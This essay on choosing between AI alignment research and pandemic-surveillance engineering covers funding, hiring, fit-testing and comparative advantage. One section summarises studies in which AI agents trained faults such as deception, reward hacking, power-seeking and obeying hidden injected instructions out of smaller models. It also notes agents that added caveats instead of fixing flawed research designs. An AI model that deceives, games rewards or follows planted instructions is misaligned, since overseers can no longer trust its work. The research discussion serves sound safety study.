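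Funding figures are patchier. Longterm Wiki, citing another overview, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. Larger figures often include other causes. For example, Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide much of Coefficient Giving's money, donated more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, but the largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health.

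Until recently, some good groups couldn't get enough money. Zvi (2025) recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but that by 2025 there were many, and a lot of them were outgrowing what the fund could give.

That may soon change. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that this could be about $37.8 billion at the company's February valuation, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving has ever given. The founders may not be able to sell their shares at that price, and they haven't promised all of the money to AI safety. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups in Washington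 could use such sums, and that giving too much to so few groups would provoke a backlash. He is writing about policy, but if the same is true of research, the main shortage will soon be of organisations that can spend money well.

### What funders and employers say they lack

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance, thinks this is already the case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours this autumn, he said that "most of the institutions that need to exist don't exist". Aviation has one body to regulate safety and another to investigate crashes, and nuclear power has international inspectors. Muehlhauser wants equivalents for AI that evaluate the most advanced models independently, investigate incidents, check companies' safety claims and hold those companies to account. He also wants narrower groups, such as one that tests whether AI systems lie or pursue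 hidden goals, and another that tracks whether people can still understand how the systems reason. He thinks many of these projects could attract large donations, but too few people are willing to build them.

Coefficient Giving has backed the claim that founders are scarce with an offer of money, though a funder will naturally notice that shortage and a research lead might see a different one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Coefficient Giving's new Project Tailwind will give founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The same post advertises the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding. He hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027.

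Employers' accounts are harder to interpret. Hiring managers report getting hundreds of applications for a single post, 670 in one case, yet some posts stay open for months. Very few applicants may be able to do the work, in which case a good one is very valuable. Or employers may not recognise skill gained in another field, or may prefer to leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. In that second case, Mara might have the skills a team needs and still spend a year applying.

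Mara already plans to ask three research leads whether they can fill posts at her level. If they can't, she should also ask why. If a lead has the money and a project ready but can't find anyone good enough to do it, Mara's estimate of what she would add stands. If the post is empty because nobody has time to supervise a new person, she wouldn't add much by filling it.

The answers may point Mara towards a different job in AI safety. A new group that investigates AI incidents needs someone to collect and search huge quantities of logs before anyone can study them. Amodo's pilot reruns a data centre's AI work on a separate server, then checks that the agreed model accounts for all the network traffic. Both kinds of work are much closer to what she has done for five years than designing experiments is. She may not have the skills to found an organisation, but founders will need early engineers.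 If her friends are mainly concerned that nobody is checking the AI companies, their argument supports these jobs at least as well as it supports alignment research.

### Whether AI will do the work first

Some of the field's newest workers are AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a study from Anthropic in which agents running on its Claude Opus 4.8 model tried to train ten faults out of smaller AI models:

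- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
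- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results so they could build on each other's work.

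The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 50% to 70% had closed 40% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

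Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score while passing the check on the model's other abilities. A researcher who saw this would normally fix the method and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. And the strongest alignment researchers may not have taken part.

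Another result in the study should worry aspiring researchers more. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with a researcher's idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that one more person proposing methods would add little when the target is this clear. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all of the agents had read the same human-written literature.

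Agents do much worse when nobody can score the answer automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and more money for renting chips. The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

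The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Anthropic used, so the contrast probably comes more from the kind of task than from the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in similar ways. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

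In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that progress of this kind could be dangerous even if the agents are honest. They worry about questions that have no clear test and that people tend to misjudge, such as whether good behaviour in an experiment means that a much more capable system is safe. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so a thousand of their studies could be worth very few independent ones, just as Mara's ten friends were worth fewer than two independent opinions. Later experiments expose errors like these in most sciences, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

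Some people think human research is losing its value. Agents already do the engineering for a few dollars an hour, and their judgement may improve within one or two model generations, before someone who starts training now has finished. Others think human work has become more valuable for the next few years, because a person who chooses the right target and catches false results can now direct far more research than before. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

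The evidence so far fits the second view better. But Bowkis and colleagues think that people are bad at judging some of the most important results, so a human check doesn't guarantee that those results are right. The second view also doesn't imply that every job is safe, because much of an empirical contributor's week has traditionally gone on the kind of engineering that the agents did without help. Mara's years of finding faults in software should help her catch errors in an agent's code, but they won't necessarily help her notice that an experiment tests the wrong thing.

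Agents that can do research engineering can also write server software, so the surveillance job is losing some of its value too. Automation changes Mara's choice only if it affects one job more than the other. She should ask both employers what their engineers did last week and how much of it an agent could have done.

### How alignment work could do harm

Safety research can make AI more capable, or more profitable, which attracts investment. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models better at doing what people asked, which helped turn them into products companies could sell. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers could have a similar effect, since a company could give them benchmarks for programming ability instead of deception.

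Research can also lend a developer credibility that it hasn't earned. A safety team may run careful tests that can't show whether a model is safe, and the company may then present those tests as though they could. The public would be misled even if every researcher were scrupulous. The same could happen outside the companies if an evaluator became known for approving models after shallow checks.

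Mara's model assumed that her work would do some good even if the importance claim was false. Suppose there is a 4% chance that it does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. Its expected value falls by 8%, because in that case she loses the benefit and also does equal harm, and surveillance becomes the better choice. After a good trial, she could accept a risk of about 13%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true risk. But a small chance of harm could reverse her decision, so she shouldn't ignore it just because she means well.

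### Whether to join a frontier company

People disagree most about joining frontier companies, which train the most advanced models. Opponents argue that these companies mainly produce more capable AI and favour safety research that helps them release the next model. They add that new employees have little influence, and that the pay, the colleagues and the hope of promotion can gradually change what they believe. Supporters reply that only insiders can study the strongest models before release with enough computing power to do it properly, and that insiders can get a safety method into use quickly. They also argue that the companies will build these models anyway, so it is better to have people there who are worried about the risks.

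80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* shows how far informed people disagree. The organization asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. The page has no date, but one adviser's reference to GPT-4 suggests it is several years old.

About four of the advisers opposed such jobs by default. One thought that speeding up AI hastens "the destruction of everything", and that this harm far outweighs side benefits such as influencing colleagues. Another called it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that a friendlier company gets there first. This adviser thought a talented person who chose safety over capabilities would help both by speeding up alignment and by slowing down AI.

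Five advisers were broadly open to the idea. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person would make almost no difference to the pace, but might influence how a company treats safety. Another thought that junior staff would usually learn enough to outweigh the harm they did. A third advised employees to spend about 95% of their time doing the job well and the rest asking about the company's decisions, because managers listen to criticism from people who perform well. The same adviser warned them against depending on the salary so much that they couldn't leave.

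The remaining two said it depended on the work. One was most wary of published research that removes an obstacle to AGI, for example by making large models cheaper to train, and told students not to worry about their projects. The other was concerned that people might slowly stop taking the risk seriously without ever hearing a good argument for dismissing it. This adviser would support taking a capabilities job to learn skills, but only if the person kept friends who worried about AI and continued to read about the risks.

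Part of the case for joining is now weaker. The adviser who mentioned the conference also assumed that speeding up AI at that time would harm safety much less than having the right people in place later would help it. If AI could soon automate its own development, as some of the forecasters in Mara's reading believe, that later period is close and losing time does more harm. By the same reasoning, though, people who already have influence inside a company matter more now than they did then.

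Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, draws both conclusions. In a plea that 80,000 Hours published this year, he asks staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current role is their best opportunity to help, and to move if it isn't. He says many technical staff, including the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, think people could hand AI research over to AI entirely as early as next year, and otherwise in 2028 or 2029. He argues that anyone who believes this should have a job that either delays the handover or makes it less likely to go badly.

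Wiblin lists eight changes he thinks staff should consider. He thinks capabilities work looks worse than before, especially if it brings the handover closer, and that purely commercial work needs less and less help. Developers now learn a lot by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but he expects this to stop working unless people make a big effort to preserve it. He sees little point in fixing symptoms while the deeper faults remain, and says safety tests must become far more credible or they will go on misleading the public. He thinks AI progress needs to slow down and that people can now do useful work towards that. He also says staff have less and less time to organise as a group, and that there are new opportunities outside the companies. He admits that all eight points are debatable and that the staff know things he doesn't.

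He also wants more insiders to object openly when their companies behave badly, so he isn't telling everyone to resign. Objecting may be difficult. Wiblin says Google DeepMind's contracts bar staff from ever criticising Google, and that OpenAI fired three safety researchers on evidence "somewhere between weak and nonexistent". Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says companies discourage current employees from discussing the risks publicly. He also quotes Robert O'Callahan, who liked his job designing faster AI chips at Google but resigned because he thought AI was already moving too fast. Others are trying to make it easier to object. Astral Codex Ten reports that Pamela Mishkin has organised a coalition of worried staff from several companies.

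For Mara, the particular job matters more than the company's name. She has five years of engineering experience, so she needs the training from a capabilities job less than a recent graduate would. She also shouldn't count on influencing the company as a new hire. A job on a safety team is easier to defend if it lets her study models she couldn't study elsewhere and leaves her free to report unwelcome results.

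### Questions to ask a team

Before she accepts an alignment post, at a frontier company or elsewhere, Mara should ask the person who would manage her what would change if the post stayed empty for a year. A useful answer is specific, such as that a test wouldn't be ready before the next model, whereas "we'd get less done" could describe any job. She should also ask how good the next-best candidate is. If that person would do the work nearly as well, Mara adds only the difference, plus whatever good the other candidate does elsewhere. She needs to ask the surveillance employer the same question, or she'll discount only one of the jobs for being easy to fill.

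Next she can ask who uses the team's results and request an example of a decision they changed, such as a developer delaying a release or dropping a training method. If only other alignment researchers read the work, it may still be valuable, but its benefits depend on someone else building on it. At a company, she should ask whether the team has ever published a result that embarrassed its employer. If it has published only reassuring results, her work there might serve as advertising for the company's product.

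Finally, Mara should ask what would make the team stop. For example, it might abandon a method that fails on larger models, or withhold a result that would help capabilities more than safety. Kirgis and colleagues' agents kept working on weak projects despite repeated criticism, and people do this too, particularly when a grant depends on the project. She should therefore also ask which project the team last abandoned and why. If the manager can't think of one, she should ask someone who has left the team.

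## Testing personal fit

Research leads can tell Mara what a typical new colleague would add to their team, but not whether she would be as good as that colleague. In her invented model, personal fit matters about as much as the choice of problem. Alignment research would do 2.3 times as much good as pandemic surveillance for someone with typical fit in both jobs, but only 8% more for Mara, because she is a much better fit for surveillance.

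### How unequal research output is

In many fields, a few people produce most of the work. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* cites a study of leaders in a range of fields, in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made only about 15%, so the average person in the top tenth contributed about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. The most productive person usually produced about 100 times as much as the least productive. Citations are even more unequal, with the top 0.01% of papers getting 1,000 times as many as the median paper.

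But these figures measure results, which exaggerate differences in ability. Researchers tend to cite the paper that everyone else cites, so a slightly better paper can get far more citations. Luck matters too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two equally skilled researchers who choose equally promising questions, one of which turns out to be much easier to answer.

Advantages also multiply. Suppose five things can each either double or halve a paper's influence: the researcher's ability, the question, the supervisor, the timing, and whether someone famous mentions it. A paper with all five in its favour has 1,024 times the influence of a paper with all five against it. Ability accounts for only a factor of four, but someone who saw only the results might think one researcher was a thousand times better than the other.

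80,000 Hours still thinks that skill almost certainly explains some of the spread, and that the spread is wider in complex jobs such as research and software engineering. Mara can only use the part of the spread she can predict before she chooses, which is probably much smaller than 100-fold. She thinks her fit in alignment is either 0.4 or 1.0, and even that 2.5-fold difference is enough to reverse her decision.

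### How well anyone can predict performance

Psychologists have spent a century testing how well employers' hiring methods predict job performance. The table gives some of the results that 80,000 Hours lists. A correlation of 0 means that a method doesn't help predict performance, and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly.

| Method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview (interviewers rate answers against traits chosen in advance) | 0.42 |
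| Job knowledge test | 0.40 |
| Work sample (a short, graded project that resembles the job) | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 |
| Match between the candidate's interests and the job | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of relevant experience | 0.07 |

Psychologists used to think that many of these methods worked better. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, found a flaw in how researchers had calculated the older figures. An employer can only measure the performance of people it hires. If it hires the people with the best test scores, its staff all have similar scores, and the test seems to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and performance upwards. When a company hires the top half of applicants on the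 test, its staff's scores are 60% as spread out as the applicants' scores, and the adjustment raises the correlation by 67%.

In many studies, however, researchers gave the test to staff the company had chosen another way. These employees' scores are almost as spread out as the applicants', so the right adjustment is usually less than 10%. Sackett and colleagues argue that their field had wrongly been making large adjustments to both kinds of study. When they redid the calculations, the estimates for most of the best methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews had the highest estimate. Some psychologists object that the new figures are too low, especially for cognitive ability tests.

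Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose Mara takes a test that good and scores two standard deviations above average, which is better than about 98% of people. The best prediction of her performance is

0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations above average

and the typical error in that prediction is

√(1 − 0.4²) = 0.92 standard deviations.

If performance follows a bell curve, hers has a 95% chance of falling between 1.0 standard deviations below average and 2.6 above. She has about a one in five chance of being worse than average, despite her very high score. Someone who scored two standard deviations below average has the same chance of being better than average.

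Unstructured interviews are the method on the list closest to trusting one's gut, and they do badly. As 80,000 Hours explains, chess grandmasters can trust their intuition because they have played thousands of games and quickly learned the results. People make only a few big career decisions, wait years for the results, and face a different job market each time.

The figure for experience means that the number of years hardly separates good performers from bad ones, not that experience is useless. Mara's five years in surveillance therefore add little support for her expected fit of 1.5 there, which has to be based on how well she has done her job. Some of her success may also be due to her team. 80,000 Hours mentions a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm poached them.

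These correlations also suggest that Mara has been too optimistic about her trial project. She assumed that it would predict her fit correctly 80% of the time, which amounts to a correlation of 0.6 if there are two equally likely levels of fit. No method in the table reaches 0.6. If the trial had the 0.33 correlation of a typical work sample, it would be right about two times in three, and its value would fall from 0.45 units to about 0.16. She needs a longer project than most employers set, several people to judge it, and other evidence to get near 80%.

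### Choosing what to test

*Test fit for roles / job types / work types, not cause areas* (freedomandutility, 2023) recommends testing fit for a type of work, and says students often make the mistake of testing fit for a cause. On this view, Mara should use her trial to find out whether she suits the type of work she tries, rather than whether she suits AI safety. Someone who disliked laboratory work on pandemics will probably dislike laboratory work on alternative proteins too, but might enjoy studying pandemics on a computer. The post recommends choosing a cause mainly by how much good one could do there, and a role by what one has enjoyed and done well. One commenter, who had watched many people's careers over ten years, strongly agreed.

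Another commenter agreed only in part, because the cause often changes the work. Drafting an international agreement on AI and suing a company over animal welfare are both legal work, but a lawyer may love one and hate the other. So a test should copy the daily tasks of a particular job as closely as possible. If Mara reproduced a paper on recognising photographs, she would learn whether she can run machine-learning experiments, but not whether she can tell deception from error in a model's output.

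A bad result would be evidence that Mara is a poor fit for research, but she could still be very good at other AI safety work, such as building systems to search the logs of AI incidents. A good result would also be some evidence that she would suit other experimental jobs, including some in pandemic research.

### Six steps, cheapest first

80,000 Hours recommends doing a series of tests, starting with the quickest and cheapest, and reconsidering the options after each one. The table adapts this series to empirical alignment research. The sums of money and the times for replication and later application tests are rough estimates.

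| Step | Time | Cost | What to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2–5 hours | Nothing | Predictions and a next experiment for each of three recent papers |
| Conversations | About 24 hours, including a book or two | Nothing | A list of what separates good researchers from average ones, with her own mark for each |
| Replication | 40–80 hours | $50–300 for chips and AI tools | One result from a paper, and a list of the errors she found on the way |
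| Project | 1–4 weeks | $100–1,000 | A three-page report, the code and a log of her decisions |
| Applications | 1–2 hours for a form, perhaps 20 more for later tests | Nothing | Several applications, to jobs as well as programmes |
| Fellowship | 10–13 weeks | Her salary, minus a stipend | A paper or a working tool, and a mentor's assessment |

A language model can summarise a paper in seconds, so a good summary no longer proves that Mara understood it. She should read the methods, write down what results she expects, and then check them. She can then propose the next experiment and ask a model to criticise it. It's a good sign if she gets annoyed about a missing comparison and wants to run it herself. If she loves the arguments about AI's future but keeps skipping the methods, she may be better suited to policy or communication.

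Mara should ask researchers what they did last Tuesday, hour by hour, and how much of it an AI agent did for them. Many people choose a career based on a fantasy of it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of professors, whom people picture lecturing in tweed when much of the job is working alone, applying for grants and doing admin. It counts in Mara's favour if the dull parts of a researcher's week sound bearable to her, and against her if she finds that she mainly wants to be able to say she works on alignment.

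Replicating a paper is the test that has changed the most. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, quotes Google DeepMind's advice that it would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Agents can now do most of that engineering, as Kirgis and colleagues found, so working code is much weaker evidence of the submitter's ability. Mara should write the core of the method without help, to check that she understands it, and let an agent build the rest. A friend could then tell the agent to hide three mistakes in the code, such as letting test questions leak into the training data. She is doing well if she finds at least two and can explain every number in the result. Stopping her checks as soon as her numbers match the paper's would be a dangerous habit in alignment research.

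For the project, she needs a small question whose answer nobody has told her. It would be a good sign if she changed the experiment when someone found a flaw in it, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not do. A polished report on a test that couldn't have failed would be a bad sign, and AI tools make it easy to produce one without noticing.

Her log should record the dead ends and who did what, because a reviewer can't otherwise tell her judgement from the agent's. She should also read each programme's rules on AI tools. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an optional test that about 394 applicants took. Its possible grades included "Cheated", for people who had misused AI.

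Applications reveal a lot about fit for the time they take, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the job. The general form for MATS takes an hour or two, and applicants who get further face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. If a deadline comes before Mara has finished the earlier steps, she should apply anyway. For the summer 2026 programme, applications closed on 18 January, decisions came between mid-March and early April, and fellows started in June. So she can't use a fellowship to decide about the surveillance job unless the employer will wait most of a year.

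A fellowship is the most realistic test, since Mara would do the actual job under an experienced researcher's supervision. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks with housing, meals, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. LASR Labs runs a 13-week programme in London in which teams of three or four write a paper together. But Mara would probably have to leave her job for either, so she should first get some good results from the smaller steps.

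### Getting honest assessments

Mara's friends will probably be kind about her project, and few of them have hired researchers. 80,000 Hours suggests asking five or more experts to assess one's chances and averaging their answers.

A formula shows how much averaging helps. Let r be the correlation between one assessor's score and real performance, n the number of assessors, and s the correlation between any two assessors' scores. The average score then has this correlation with performance:

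r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)s)

If each assessor reaches 0.3 and their scores correlate with each other at 0.3 (both figures are invented), five assessors combined reach 0.45, higher than any single method in the table. If their scores correlate at 0.6, perhaps because they all trained at the same place, five reach only 0.36. So Mara should look for people from different organisations, such as a research lead at a company, another at a nonprofit, an academic supervisor, a mentor from a training programme, and someone who used to hire for a safety team but has left.

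She can also borrow what makes structured interviews work by giving everyone the same report and the same questions, and asking for a number before any discussion:

1. Out of 100 people who apply for this kind of job, how many would have done better work than this?
2. Would you interview the person who wrote it?
3. What is the most serious weakness, and how quickly do people usually fix it?

She shouldn't tell one assessor what another thinks, or introduce herself as somebody's friend. Senior people are busy, so a three-page report will get more answers than a folder of code.

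People also need permission to be discouraging. Rogers-Smith recommends telling them how helpful it would be to learn early that you should switch to something else. Mara can say this truthfully because she has a good job offer that she would take if alignment work didn't suit her.

### What the training programmes report

The figures in the next table come from the programmes themselves, and each programme counts slightly different things.

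| Programme | Admission | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.7%) | Too early to say. Of everyone who finished before 2026, 75% now work in the field |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 30 or 35 offers to 571 applicants (5–6%) | 6 of the 26 who finished had jobs to go to, all agreed before the course |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | No rate given | Over 80% produced papers and more than 40% joined Anthropic |

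MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that about 6% of applicants who chose empirical research got an offer, compared with 2% of those who chose computing infrastructure, the track closest to Mara's current job. Applicants could choose more than one track. The 2% is only 6 people out of 277, so it could easily change next time. The report is one of a set of unsigned analyses from May 2026 that read like working documents.

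MATS claims the 75% figure on its website, and the "field" it refers to includes AI transparency and security as well as alignment. MATS had already selected these people as promising, so many of them might have found jobs in AI safety without the programme. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports a survey of 123 alumni, who credited the programme with connections and a stronger CV more often than with skills. The survey was voluntary, so successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

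ARENA, a five-week course in machine-learning skills for safety work, is unusually open about this problem. Besides the six people who already had jobs, six more were applying for them, and two of those openings came directly from the course. Eight of the 26 participants were already doing AI safety work or a fellowship when they joined. Twelve had a PhD or were studying for one, and only four had worked as software engineers for more than a year. Mara would be competing with people who have much more research experience, though earlier courses took more mid-career engineers.

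Participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks, so missing the course might delay a motivated person by about a month. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

Anthropic's figures come from a single cohort, and a company that trains people partly for its own teams will naturally hire many of them. Mara can't learn much from these figures about her own chances of getting in.

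### How to read a rejection

When a programme rejects 94% of applicants, most people who would have done well there should expect to be rejected too. Suppose MATS accepts 15% of applicants whose fit is 1.0 and 4% of those whose fit is 0.4 (both rates are invented). The chances of rejection are then 85% and 96%, so a rejection would multiply the odds that Mara has the better fit by 0.85/0.96, or 0.89, and lower the probability only from 50% to 47%. An offer would multiply the odds by 3.75 and raise the probability to 79%.

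If her other numbers stay the same, surveillance becomes the better choice once her chance of having the better fit drops below about 41%. It would take three independent rejections like this one to lower it that far. Real rejections are rarely independent, because several programmes may reject her for the same gap in her CV.

A rejection also means more at some stages than at others. Of the 2,077 people who didn't get an offer from MATS in summer 2026, 1,399 were rejected before any mentor reviewed them, largely on a language model's scores. The first screen removed only the roughly 10% of applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. If Mara failed it, she should take that seriously, or at least check whether she had described her experience badly. A rejection at the final stage means much less, because MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests that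 selectors can at best hope to identify the people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

That analysis compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, everything on the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* looked at a coding test in the same cohorts. Applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but among fellows, scores had almost no relation to ratings, and in two cohorts the correlation was slightly negative.

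Both results come from cohorts of 55 to 71 fellows, and both have the problem that Sackett and colleagues studied. Only people who got in received a rating, and they had got in partly because of their coding scores, so those scores were too similar to predict much. The test may well separate strong applicants from very weak ones. But a good applicant who scored slightly lower than another shouldn't conclude that she would be a worse researcher.

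Selectors also disagree with each other. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, a group run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI rejected 80 applicants who had taken a five-hour engineering test for it. Other mentors still shortlisted 29% of them. MATS's own application score had almost no correlation with the test results, though everyone who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection.

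Reapplying can work. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors shortlisted 15.2% of people who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of new applicants. This may be partly because people who came close the first time are the most likely to reapply, so Mara can't expect to double her chances just by applying again. She should reapply when she has something new to show.

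A fellow who later fails to get an extension has learned much more about their fit. MATS's *Winter 2026* says that roughly 80% of fellows who applied for another 6 to 12 months of funding got it, so a rejection puts someone in roughly the bottom fifth of those who applied. It also comes after people have watched them do the work.

### Giving up too early and carrying on too long

In Mara's model, she loses 2.44 units of good if her fit in alignment is 1.0 and she gives up, and 1.72 if it is 0.4 and she goes ahead. Because giving up wrongly loses more, she should carry on a little longer when the evidence is evenly balanced, provided she can still take the other job.

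Very capable people often underrate themselves, and beginners tend to enjoy the work less than they will later. Rogers-Smith points out that some people are miserable only because they think they should already be good. Mara shouldn't judge her fit by a bad first fortnight. After five years as an engineer, she is used to being competent, so her first failed experiments may feel worse to her than they would to a student.

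A fairer measure is how fast she improves compared with people who have similar experience. She could set aside one week of the project to fix the weaknesses her assessors named, then send them the new version. If the same faults remain, that is a worse sign than a poor first draft.

Persisting too long is harder to notice, because each bad result can be explained away. The programme was very competitive, the assessor was in a hurry, or the chips kept failing. Any of these may be true, but if Mara treats every rejection as bad luck and every kind remark as evidence, no result could persuade her to stop. She should write down in advance what would count as a reason to stop, for example that at least four of the five assessors wouldn't interview her and that her extra week of work didn't change their minds. If each assessor wrongly rejected good work one time in three, and they judged independently,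 four or more would reject the same good work less than 5% of the time. They would all be reading the same report, so the real figure is higher, and she might reasonably try one more project on a different question before accepting their judgment.

Mara doesn't have to feel certain before she stops testing. 80,000 Hours suggests stopping when the best guess no longer changes, or when the time set aside for the decision runs out. If the replication, the project and the assessments all point the same way, another month of tests probably won't change her mind, and the surveillance employer is still waiting for an answer.

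## Using comparative advantage when many people get the same advice

The friends who tell Mara to retrain are probably telling other people the same thing. If they all follow the advice, they will compete for the same few posts while other useful jobs go unfilled. A good trial project would show that Mara can do alignment research, but not that she should do it rather than someone else.

### Why the best job for one person changes in a group

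Noor and Ilan are invented people with the same two options as Mara. The table shows how many units of good each would do in each job.

| Person | Alignment | Surveillance | Given up by moving to surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Ilan | 10 | 3 | 7 |

If there are two alignment posts, both people should go into alignment, where together they do 18 units. Each can work this out without knowing that the other exists. Benjamin Todd starts with a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) to show that comparative advantage sometimes doesn't matter.

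The answer changes if there is only one post of each kind. With Ilan in alignment and Noor in surveillance, they do 16 units of good, but if they swap they do only 11. Noor gives up much less than Ilan by leaving alignment, so her comparative advantage is in surveillance, even though she would do more good in alignment if Ilan weren't there.

The result is odder in Todd's own example, where Carlie would do 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would do 1 and 4. If there is one post of each kind, Dave should do the research, even though he is worse at it than Carlie and would do four times as much good in outreach. His personal fit also favours outreach, where he is 57% as productive as Carlie, compared with 50% in research. But he would give up only 3 units of good by doing research, while Carlie would give up 5.

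Personal fit compares someone with the typical person in one job. To find her comparative advantage, Mara also has to know what the other candidates could do instead. In her model, a typical person does 6.94 units of good in alignment and 3 in surveillance. Suppose she and a typical person are the only candidates for one post of each kind. If Mara takes surveillance and the other person takes alignment, they do 11.44 units in total. If they swap, they do 7.86. Even if Mara's fit in alignment turned out to be 1.0, the total after swapping would rise only to 9.94, because she'd still be the better surveillance engineer. If there were room for both of them in alignment, they would do 11.80 units there, and alignment would regain its original lead of 0.36. Mara's better choice therefore depends on whether alignment posts are scarce.

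### When other people's choices matter

Comparative advantage matters because posts are scarce, and also because some jobs depend on others. Todd imagines a community in which each nonprofit worker costs $2. It has 30 people who could each produce 3 units of value in nonprofit work or donate $4 from a better-paid job, and 30 who could each produce 1 unit or donate $2. The second group should earn the money, even though its members earn less. If they all do, they raise $60, enough to employ the whole first group, who produce 90 units. If 20 of the first group earn the money instead, they raise $80 and employ the other 40 people, who produce only 60 units.

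A community also needs to think more about comparative advantage when its members' skills don't match its needs. If 70% of its members are best suited to research and 30% to operations, but it needs equal numbers in each, some of those best suited to research should work in operations.

This reasoning works only if people respond to each other's choices. If Dave will take the outreach post whatever Carlie does, she would add nothing by joining him, so she should do the research. Noor and Ilan could go wrong in the same way. If Noor accepts the only alignment post a month before Ilan hears about it, his best remaining option is surveillance, and they end up with 11 units.

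Todd was unsure how much comparative advantage matters in a large community, where adding one person hardly changes how much the next can contribute. It probably matters more for a single job, or for a speciality of fifty people, than for alignment research as a whole.

### Two common mistakes

The right comparison when judging one's comparative advantage is with everyone who could fill the post, and that group differs from job to job. An engineer who has never heard of AI safety could write software for pandemic surveillance, but might not apply for a job studying deceptive models. Mara could misjudge her comparative advantage by comparing herself only with her friends. If they include three brilliant engineers, she may decide that engineering isn't her comparative advantage, although few applicants for a particular post could match her. If none of them can program, she may overrate herself.

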